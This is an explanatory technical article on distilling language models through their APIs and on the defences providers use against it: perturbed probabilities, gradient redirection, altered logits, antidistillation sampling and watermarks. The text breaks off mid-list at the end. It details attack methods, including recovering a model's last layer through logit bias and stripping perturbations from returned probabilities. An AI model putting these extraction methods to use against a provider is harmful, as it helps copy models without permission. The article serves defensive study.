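# Perturbing and Watermarking API Outputs to Resist Distillation

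## What is distillation through an API, and what can the provider change?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, usually to get a small model that costs less to run than the large one. Distillation also works on somebody else's model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. A customer who stores enough answers can use them as a training set for a student model.

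A distiller here is someone who, without the provider's permission, collects answers to train another model. An honest user is a customer who wants the answers for their own sake. Providers can try to block distillers, return less information to everyone, or alter the answers. Output perturbation changes the returned probabilities or text so that they make worse training data. A text watermark adds a statistical pattern to the choice of words, which the provider can later test for with a secret key.

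### How a model turns scores into text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. For example, three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at $T=1$. At $T=2$ the probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%, and at $T=0.5$ the most likely token has a probability of about 87%.

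The software then samples by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. As the temperature goes to zero, the draw becomes deterministic and always selects the top-scoring token. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and in many of them another token would have served the reader equally well. Both perturbation and watermarking make use of this freedom to choose other tokens.

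### Matching probabilities and imitating text

The older form of distillation uses the probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is far larger than the chance of it being mistaken for a carrot. A student that trains on the full set of probabilities ("soft targets") learns these similarities, which a bare label omits. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term,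 the student misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

For a language model, the same idea means matching the teacher's probabilities at every token position. With $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the student and $x_{\le t}$ for the text so far, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x_{\le t}) \log p_S(v \mid x_{\le t}),$$

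where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In practice people often store only the few highest-scoring tokens per position, as *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) notes of machine translation.

The other form needs no probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a translation model translate its whole training set and then trained a smaller model on those translations as if they were ordinary data. Fine-tuning a language model on another model's answers follows the same recipe. The student minimises the standard next-token loss over the $N$ tokens the teacher wrote:

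$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_S(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

When the teacher samples at temperature 1, the text loss is a noisy estimate of the soft loss, because each token the teacher writes is one random draw from $p_T$. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have already restricted access to token probabilities. A distiller who has only the text can make up some of the difference by collecting more of it.

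### Why distillers want reasoning traces

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, are more useful for training a student than the answer alone. Traces contain the teacher's breakdown of the problem, and each step gives the student more tokens to imitate, while a bare answer such as "42" provides only one or two.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured how removing the worked steps from a teacher's answers affects the student. He collected answers to 10,000 prompts from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-14B, and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. The student solved 67.8% of the problems on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, when trained on answers with the worked steps, and 31.4% when trained on answers without them. Programming scores did not fall, presumably because a program already spells out the steps of its solution.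 Some of the drop in mathematics may also occur because a student trained only on bare answers learns to answer without working through the problem.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar internal comparison, in which two training runs began from the same pretrained student. One used the teacher's exact traces, and the other used what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. But after a further round of training, that student led only at the largest compute budget tested, and the other did better at smaller budgets, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

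Distillers also seem to find reasoning traces valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek asked Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

### What the distiller sees and what the provider cannot see

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender knows. Libon and colleagues describe a distiller by three things: the number of calls it can make to the teacher (the query budget $Q$), the number of distinct prompts it has to send (the data budget $D$), and an interface profile $P$. The profile covers everything the API accepts and returns, including whether it returns token probabilities or only text, whether it shows traces or summaries, and whether the customer can write the first words of the model's reply. Anything the distiller does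 afterwards on its own machines, such as filtering, cleaning and training, is not counted because the provider has no control over it.

Separating $Q$ from $D$ is useful in practice because good prompts take effort to produce, while reusing one takes only another call. A distiller with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 calls can send each prompt four times and keep the best answers.

Jiang estimates that a few thousand queries, enough for an academic experiment, cost tens of dollars. The campaigns that companies describe are much larger. In its post of 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the post contains no data that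 outsiders could use to recompute them. In September, Anthropic made a larger accusation, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the American companies' claims.

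Even if the true numbers were a tenth of these, they would exceed the budgets in the research literature. Libon and colleagues used 5,231 prompts, a budget they took from an earlier paper. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February post is almost thirty times that size.

To tailor a defence, the provider would need to know who is distilling, and it does not know this for certain. The campaigns Anthropic describes spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, fewer than 700 per account, and Anthropic says that one reseller network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single distillation prompt can also look like ordinary work. The example in Anthropic's post asks for data analysis with complete reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that some distillers never use the API themselves and instead buy logs of legitimate accounts' conversations.

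The provider also does not know which student model the data will train. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, therefore design their perturbation against a proxy student, a stand-in model that the provider runs itself, hoping that whatever harms the proxy will also harm the real student. The provider cannot see what happens to the text after delivery, including any cleaning that might undo the perturbation.

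The provider can change the distribution of its outputs. It can distort the probabilities it returns, bias how it samples each token, retrain the teacher model to write differently, or rewrite a finished answer before sending it.

### The provider's problem as an optimisation

Savani and colleagues state two goals for a perturbation: students that train on the altered text should do worse than students that train on the normal text, and the altered text should remain probable under the unaltered teacher. Written as a single problem, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original teacher and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ for the version released to customers, this becomes

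$$\max_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \ \mathcal{L}\big(\text{student trained on } \pi_{\text{rel}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{harm to honest users}(\pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \varepsilon .$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the student's loss on the tasks the provider wants to protect, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of usefulness the provider will tolerate.

Neither half is computable as it stands. The first would require training an unknown student for every candidate defence. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, replace it with a score $v(x,y)$, an estimate of how much training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would help a student. For the second they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and require that on average over prompts

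$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{rel}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \varepsilon .$$

The measure grows when the released model writes things the original would rarely have written. With the student held fixed, this version has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

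The provider starts with the teacher's normal probability for each answer and shrinks it according to how instructive the answer is. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the probabilities shrink, and a larger $\varepsilon$ permits a larger $\lambda$.

KL divergence is a poor measure of what a customer cares about. Suppose the provider forces one particular synonym at ten places where the teacher would have chosen it half the time. Each forced choice adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence, for a total of 6.9. Forcing one wrong digit to which the teacher gave a 1% chance adds only $\log 100$, or 4.6, so the harmless synonyms count for more in the bound than the wrong digit.

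Experimenters mostly measure usefulness by test scores instead. Jiang divides the student's score under a defence by its score without one, and compares this with the fraction of the teacher's own score that the defence destroys. Test scores also don't measure whether a person can follow the teacher's reasoning. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling sometimes produced a correct final answer after steps full of meaningless tokens or fragments in another language.

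Legitimate users and distillers receive the same text. A clear explanation helps both a person and a student model because it lays out the steps in order. If the provider could recognise distillers, it could serve worse text only to them. *Caliber* (2026), a defence for APIs that return scores, aims to give benign accounts unmodified outputs, but acknowledges in its threat model that a provider cannot reliably separate extraction from legitimate heavy use. Without that separation, any perturbation affects legitimate users as well as distillers.

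A provider may still be able to resist distillation by changing its wording slightly. A person reads an answer for its meaning and barely notices which of two synonyms appears, but training uses every token across thousands of answers. A slight, consistent bias in wording could therefore in principle add up in the student without readers noticing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is enough such bias to do real damage.

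### Degrading the student, marking the student, marking the text

"Protecting" a model's outputs can refer to three aims that are often conflated but call for different evidence of success. Degrading the student means that the copy performs worse. Marking the student means that the copy performs normally but carries a trace that the provider can detect by querying it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) pursues this second aim by using a proxy student to alter the teacher's outputs, then looking for a fingerprint in models fine-tuned on them. Marking the text means that the provider can recognise its model's outputs wherever they appear, whether or not anyone trains on them.

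Allouah and colleagues use a school problem as an example. Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months; how far does he drive in nine years? The wordings below are illustrations, not outputs of real systems.

| Aim | How the answer might read | Where the provider looks for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary answer) | A year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles a year. In nine years he drives 9 × 111,000 = 999,000 miles. | Nowhere |
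| Degrade the student | Three the periods yearly, so so 111,000 of driving. Nine by it the year. The answer is 999,000 miles. | The student's test scores |
| Mark the student | There are three four-month periods in a year, which gives 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles. Over nine years, that gives 9 × 111,000 = 999,000 miles. | The student's word choices when the provider questions it |
| Mark the text | Each year contains three four-month spans, so Jack covers 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles yearly. Across nine years this makes 9 × 111,000 = 999,000 miles. | The text itself, with the secret key |

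The degraded row is deliberately crude, and newer methods are designed to do damage that a reader would not notice. The two marked answers are as good as the original for a person and nearly as good for a distiller. They don't prevent anyone from training a student, but they might help the provider show afterwards that a student was trained on its outputs. The two kinds of marking also overlap, because a watermark in the text can leave a detectable trace in a model trained on it, an effect known as radioactivity.

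Either kind of mark is hard to place in arithmetic. The numbers and symbols can't be changed, so only the connecting words can carry a pattern. A few dozen of those words are too few to prove anything, because any writer might choose "spans" instead of "periods". The mark becomes evidence only when the same preference in wording recurs over a large body of text.

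## Can noise in the returned probabilities stop a student?

Before language models, prediction APIs mostly served classifiers, which return a probability for each label in a fixed list. Over several years, researchers developed effective ways to alter those probabilities so that a student trained to copy them would learn badly. But if the most likely label stays correct, a distiller can discard the probabilities and train on that label alone.

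### Returning less

Exact probabilities can reveal a simple model completely. Each one gives an equation in the model's unknown parameters, so a distiller with enough answers can solve for the parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to a digit-reading model they had trained on Amazon's service. The attack took 650 queries and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

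An API can interfere with an equation-solving attack by rounding 0.7234 to 0.7, or by returning only the label. Either change means the attacker needs more queries, but neither prevents copying. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class linear models with over 99% agreement after 827 queries on average. Small neural networks took about 108,200 queries per model, and the copies reached 99.16% agreement on test inputs.

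*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed returning misleading probabilities instead of hiding them. Its method, the reverse sigmoid, keeps the top label and blurs the differences among the rest. The aim was to force the distiller to discard the probabilities, so even if the method fully succeeded, the distiller would still have the labels.

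### Turning the student's gradient

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried to do more damage than that by attacking the student's training directly. For each example, a student trained by gradient descent computes the direction in which to move its parameters to reduce its loss, then takes a small step that way. The provider chooses the returned probabilities so that this step goes in a wrong direction.

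Let $y$ be the teacher's true probabilities over $K$ classes, $\tilde y$ the altered ones, and $F(x;w)$ the student's own probabilities for input $x$ with parameters $w$. The student minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k \tilde y_k \log F(x;w)_k$, so its step points along

$$a = \sum_k \tilde y_k \, \nabla_w \log F(x;w)_k = G^{\top}\tilde y .$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction that would make the student more confident in class $k$. The step is therefore a weighted sum of $K$ directions, and the provider controls the weights. With the true probabilities the step would have been $u = G^{\top}y$. The provider solves

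$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert_2} - \frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \tilde y_k = 1,\quad \lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon .$$

The objective equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two steps, so maximising it turns the student's step as far as possible from its true direction. The last constraint limits the total change in the probabilities to $\varepsilon$. An optional constraint keeps the top class unchanged.

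The provider can't compute $G$ for a student it has never seen, so it uses a proxy student. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a proxy with random, untrained parameters. They conjecture that a model with a high loss gives more useful gradients.

Their heuristic solver tries each output that puts all the probability on one class and keeps the one, $y^*$, that changes the gradient's direction the most. It then mixes $y^*$ with the model's true output $y$ to get $\tilde y = (1-\alpha)y + \alpha y^*$, using the largest $\alpha$ that the distance limit allows.

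### A three-class example

Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1. The proxy student is a single-layer classifier that has learned nothing yet and gives each class one third. For such a student, the angle between two steps is the same as the angle between the vectors $\tilde y - p$ and $y - p$, where $p$ is the student's current output. The true step points along

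$$y - p = (0.367,\ -0.133,\ -0.233),$$

which means more cat, less dog and still less fox.

An answer of pure cat would turn the step by 9°, pure dog by 111° and pure fox by 129°, so the solver chooses fox. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the mixing weight is one third, and the API returns

$$\tilde y = (0.467,\ 0.133,\ 0.400).$$

Cat still comes first, but the student's step has turned by 58°. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the API returns (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), which turns the step by 95° but also gives the honest user the wrong animal as the top answer. When the step has turned by more than 90°, a small step makes the student worse on the true probabilities.

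The same limit does less harm to a confident answer. If the teacher had given cat 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the result at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ would be about 0.53 for cat and 0.46 for fox, so cat would still be the top label. This difference matters because many distillers of classifiers sent unsuitable pictures. For example, a distiller who wanted to copy a dog-breed classifier but had no dog photographs might send photographs of cats. The teacher is unsure about such pictures, so a perturbation changes their labels more easily than those of honest users' clear photographs.

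### How much the students lost

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four extraction attacks, each with a budget of 50,000 queries. The strongest attack sent pictures from another dataset. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, it produced a student with 99.1% accuracy. Their defense, prediction poisoning, reduced this to 69.8% and lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a task with 200 bird species, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the teacher's fell by two points.

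On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, settings that kept the teacher within 10% of its normal accuracy turned the student's gradient by only about 25° on average, even when the provider knew the student's parameters. A student whose steps are off by 25° still makes progress, but more slowly.

Computing the perturbation was also slow, because $G$ requires one backward pass through the proxy for every class. On a task with 256 classes, the time per prediction rose from 5 to 816 milliseconds, an increase of about 3.2 milliseconds per class. At that rate, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need more than five minutes to generate each token.

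*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) uses the fact that the distiller's pictures are unsuitable. The API checks whether an input resembles the teacher's training data, for instance from the teacher's confidence. It returns the true prediction for familiar inputs, but for unfamiliar ones it shifts the prediction towards the output of a second model that gives wrong answers. On a dataset of 17 flower species, this cut the student's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The teacher's accuracy was about 91% in both cases.

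The defence is weaker when the distiller's inputs match the teacher's task. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, tested it on the 200 bird species, at a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by one point. It raised the student's error by about 23 points when the distiller sent unrelated pictures, but by about 13 when the distiller sent pictures of matching classes. A distiller of language models can easily find matching inputs, since ordinary questions about mathematics or programming are what the teacher is meant to answer.

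Mazeika and colleagues also proposed gradient redirection, which solves a simpler problem than prediction poisoning. The provider picks a target direction $z$ and maximises $\langle G^{\top}\tilde y, z\rangle$ under the same distance limit. This objective is linear in $\tilde y$, and a greedy procedure finds the exact optimum. It ranks the classes by how far each pushes the student along $z$, takes probability from the lowest-ranked classes, and gives up to $\varepsilon/2$ to the highest. In the cat example, with $z$ opposite to the true step and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the procedure moves 0.3 from cat to fox and leaves dog unchanged. The result, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), turns the step by 69°, compared with 58° for the earlier solver.

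Double backpropagation computes the whole ranking with roughly as much compute as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. The full defence uses the same $z$ for every query so that the pushes add up over training instead of cancelling. It also assumes that the provider trains its proxy on the distiller's own queries.

Even so, small changes to the probabilities achieved little. A student copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with suitable pictures had a 9% error rate without a defence. Gradient redirection raised this to 9.5% when it moved the probabilities by an average distance of 0.1, and to 15.5% at 0.5. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by one point, the student's error reached 16.4% with gradient redirection and 12.6% with prediction poisoning, so the student still classified more than four in five pictures correctly.

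### Why a correct top label sets a floor

A distiller who receives (0.467, 0.133, 0.400) can replace it with "cat" before training begins. If the defence always preserves the top class, doing this for every answer produces exactly the dataset that a label-only API would have supplied. However cleverly the provider distorts the other numbers, the distiller can always do at least as well as a student trained on labels:

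$$\text{accuracy under the defence} \ \ge\ \text{accuracy from true labels alone}.$$

The defence can therefore remove at most the advantage of true probabilities over true labels. Orekondy and colleagues found that this advantage was under one percentage point in many cases, including 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. It grew with the number of classes and reached 23.4 points on the 200 bird species, where the probabilities show which birds look alike.

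Orekondy and colleagues also tested the defences against students trained on the top label. The reverse sigmoid and the label-preserving version of prediction poisoning lost most of their effect, and the students recovered up to all of their original accuracy. The version of prediction poisoning that is allowed to change the top label held up better, still lowering the student's accuracy by nine points on CIFAR-10. The other countermeasures they tried, including different architectures, other optimisers and repeated queries, worked no better for the distiller.

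Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern for gradient redirection. Students trained on the top label usually did worse than students trained on the altered probabilities, but they could keep their accuracy better under heavy perturbation. To push a student below the accuracy it can reach from top labels alone, the provider has to return wrong labels, some of which will reach honest users.

### Undoing the noise

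A distiller may also try to recover the true probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that the outputs of earlier defences stay correlated with the true probabilities and so leak information about them. Prediction poisoning adds exactly $\varepsilon/2$ to one class and shrinks all the others by the same factor, so in the cat example the ratio of cat to dog is still 3.5 to 1. A distiller who knows the method and the value of $\varepsilon$ can subtract 0.3 from fox and scale cat and dog back up until the total is one, which recovers the original (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

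The distiller has to guess which class the provider raised. It can't have been dog, because subtracting 0.3 would leave a negative probability. It could have been cat, which would imply that the teacher had classified the photograph as a fox. The distiller could check this with a half-trained student or by looking at the photograph. With hundreds of classes there are more candidates, though a large $\varepsilon$ rules out every class whose returned probability is below $\varepsilon/2$.

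Adaptive misinformation avoids this leak where it fully replaces the true output, because the wrong answer then contains nothing to recover. But an honest user with an unusual photograph also gets a false answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi also accept that neither their defence nor earlier ones suit customers who need reliable confidence values, such as a clinic that sends every uncertain scan to a doctor.

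Ma and colleagues took another route in 2021 and built the distortion into the teacher. They trained a "nasty teacher" to classify correctly while moving its full set of probabilities away from those of an ordinary network. The training loss combines two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nasty}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{nasty}} \,\|\, p_{\text{normal}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the correct labels and $\omega$ sets the strength of the distortion. Shown a BMW, a nasty teacher may rank carrot above garbage truck, and a student that copies its probabilities learns false similarities.

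A nasty teacher is useful to honest users only if its top label is right, so the floor applies to it too. In 2022, Jandial and colleagues also worked around the distortion itself, training much better students from nasty teachers than plain distillation had produced.

### Why providers restricted logits

Language model providers were already withholding most token probabilities in 2022. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned only the top 2% and AI21 Studio only the top 0.03%.

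Two results in 2024 gave them a further reason, unrelated to training a student. A language model computes its logits in its last step as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is an internal vector of length $d$, typically a few thousand, and $W$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $W$. If $d$ were 2, any third logit vector would be a weighted sum of two earlier ones that point in different directions, however large the vocabulary.

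An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Collect more than $d$ complete logit vectors from different prompts.
2. Stack them into a matrix and count its independent directions. The count is $d$, the width of the model.
3. Read off the space those directions span, which gives $W$ up to an unknown $d \times d$ change of coordinates.

Returning only a few top tokens did not hide the other tokens' scores when an API let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker could lift any token into the visible list, read its score and subtract the bias. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4,096.

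The attack recovers one layer and the size of the model. It doesn't copy the model's abilities, which a distiller would still have to train into a student. But restricting logits blocks both the attack and distillation from logits, and few customers need a score for every token.

### A matrix that alters the logits

Some developers may still want to return logits. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, propose altering them with a learned matrix. They describe what a student gains from logits by means of conditional mutual information. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token and $Z$ the teacher's logits. Then

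$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity tells how much the logits reveal about the text for someone who already knows the next token.

Suppose two equally likely prompts both continue with "Paris". One asks for the capital of France and the other for the city of the Eiffel Tower. An observer who knows only that the next token is "Paris" can't tell which prompt came before it, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the teacher ranks "Lyon" second for the capital prompt and "London" second for the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logits identify the prompt, and the conditional mutual information is one bit. It would be zero if the API returned only the token "Paris". A student that matches logits learns from this kind of difference in the logits.

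Fang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and multiply its logits by a matrix, $Z' = MZ$. A full matrix over the vocabulary would have billions of entries, so they write $M = E + AB$, where $E$ is the identity and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank 32. Training starts from $M = E$, which changes nothing, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Z', Y) + \lambda \cos(g, g').$$

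The first term keeps the correct token likely. In the second, $g$ is the gradient that a proxy student would get from the original logits, and $g'$ is the gradient it would get from the altered logits. The method uses the same idea as prediction poisoning, but the provider learns one matrix in advance instead of solving a new problem for each query. During training, the cosine between $g$ and $g'$ fell from 1 to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102°.

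The theory behind the method is weaker than its name suggests. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by $M$ cannot increase the conditional mutual information, but they don't prove that it decreases it. If $M$ is invertible, the information stays the same, because anyone who knows $M$ can compute the original logits from the altered ones. A matrix of the form $E + AB$ is invertible except in special cases, so $M$ most likely scrambles the information without removing it, and any harm to students comes from the misdirected gradient. The method wouldn't stop the 2024 attack on the last layer either, since $MWh$ still has only $d$ independent directions.

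The experiments used two teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five smaller students. The students came from the same model families as the teachers because matching logits token by token requires a shared vocabulary. The tasks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and MATH-500. Each student trained on worked answers and the teacher's logits, weighted equally. Fang and colleagues also trained students on the worked answers alone, which shows how well a distiller could do by ignoring the logits.

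The table gives accuracy in per cent for the standard distillation loss. The last column is the distiller's best accuracy with the original logits minus its best accuracy with the altered ones. In both cases, the distiller can choose to ignore the logits.

| Task | Student | Answers only | With original logits | With altered logits | Points lost by a distiller who can ignore the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
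| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39 | 73.09 | 71.65 | 1.44 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83 | 62.85 | 58.53 | 4.02 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85 | 46.25 | 42.91 | 0 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 59.85 | 60.47 | 58.89 | 0.62 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.40 | 50.80 | 44.00 | 1.40 |

The altered logits did lower the accuracy of students that kept using them. The largest drop was 12 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a different distillation loss. One student trained on altered logits calculated each item on a bakery bill correctly, but added them up to 794 dollars instead of 694 and then repeated "794" over and over.

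But a distiller would notice such a student and could stop using the logits. That would limit the loss to about four points on GSM8K in the worst of these cases, and to 1.4 points on MATH-500 (seven problems out of 500). The defended teacher itself lost 3.4 points on MATH-500, more than that distiller would. The comparison slightly favors the distiller, because the answers for GSM8K and MATH came with the datasets, while a real distiller might have to use answers the teacher wrote.

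None of the four distillation losses that Fang and colleagues tested is designed to estimate the matrix and undo it. The defence also did less damage to students that differed from the proxy. On GSM8K, scores fell by an average of 8.79 points for the proxy models themselves and 4.52 points for the other students.

The matrix adds nothing for a provider that already withholds logits. Anyone distilling that provider's model trains on its text, just as someone distilling a classifier could train on the top label. But the provider can change text without making it wrong, which it can't do with a label.

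## Can a model choose words that teach a student badly?

Some plausible next words may do more harm than others to a student that trains on a language model's text. A provider could sample the harmful ones more often while keeping the final answer correct. Savani and colleagues presented a method for finding such words, called antidistillation sampling, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the teacher's last layer for a similar purpose, which avoids extra computation at each token. Both methods harmed students from model families other than the proxy's. Both are hard to tune, because a modest increase in strength can ruin the teacher along with the student.

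### From one training step to a penalty

The method starts from the effect of a single token on the proxy student, with parameters $\theta$. A downstream loss $\ell(\theta)$ measures how badly the proxy performs on the task the provider wants to protect. In the experiments, this is the proxy's next-token loss on the teacher's worked solutions to held-out problems.

Suppose the teacher has written $x_{\le t}$ and could continue with token $v$. If the proxy trained on that token, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ would move its parameters to

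$$\theta^{+}_v = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_P(v \mid x_{\le t};\theta),$$

where $p_P$ is the proxy's probability. The change in the downstream loss is

$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\theta^{+}_v) - \ell(\theta).$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, training on $v$ has made the proxy worse at the protected task. The provider wants tokens like that, provided the teacher also finds them plausible, so it samples from

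$$p_{\text{ADS}}(v) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v \mid x_{\le t}) + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\Big).$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\tau$ is the temperature. Adding $\lambda\Delta$ to the log-probabilities has the same effect as adding it to the scaled logits, because the two differ only by a constant that softmax cancels. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples normally. Savani and colleagues call $\Delta$ a penalty, although a positive value makes a token more likely. The formula resembles the exact solution that Allouah and colleagues derived for whole answers, with $-\Delta$ measuring how instructive a token is.

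Computing $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow. To produce a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the provider would need to run 100,000 trial training steps and evaluate the proxy on all the held-out problems after each one.

### Two slightly different copies of the proxy

For a small step size, the change in loss is proportional to an inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(v)}{\eta} = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_P(v \mid x_{\le t};\theta)\big\rangle .$$

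The factor $\eta$ is the same for every token, so the provider can absorb it into $\lambda$. The first gradient, $g = \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta)$, doesn't depend on the prompt or the token, so the provider computes it once and stores it. The second gradient is still a problem because it differs for every token in the vocabulary.

But the inner product can also be read the other way round. It is the rate at which the proxy's log-probability of $v$ changes when its parameters move along $g$. The provider can estimate this rate by moving the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in each direction and comparing the results:

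$$\widehat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p_P(v \mid x_{\le t};\theta+\epsilon g) - \log p_P(v \mid x_{\le t};\theta-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Since $g$ points towards higher loss, $\theta+\epsilon g$ is a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the protected task, and $\theta-\epsilon g$ is slightly better. One forward pass through each copy gives the log-probabilities of all tokens at once. A token gets a high penalty if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does, because training on such a token pulls a student towards the worse copy.

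In gradient redirection, Mazeika and colleagues ranked an image classifier's classes by the same inner product, with a target direction $z$ in place of Savani and colleagues' $g$. But antidistillation sampling uses the ranking to pick tokens and returns only text.

If the distance $\epsilon$ is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the copies, because models usually run in a low-precision number format. If it is too large, the log-probabilities no longer change linearly. Savani and colleagues used 0.0001 in their first version and 0.01 in later experiments. They also computed the inner product exactly, which gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower because it ruled out a fast implementation of the attention layers.

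The full procedure has a preparation stage and a loop. To prepare, the provider does three things once:

1. Let the teacher write worked solutions to the held-out problems.
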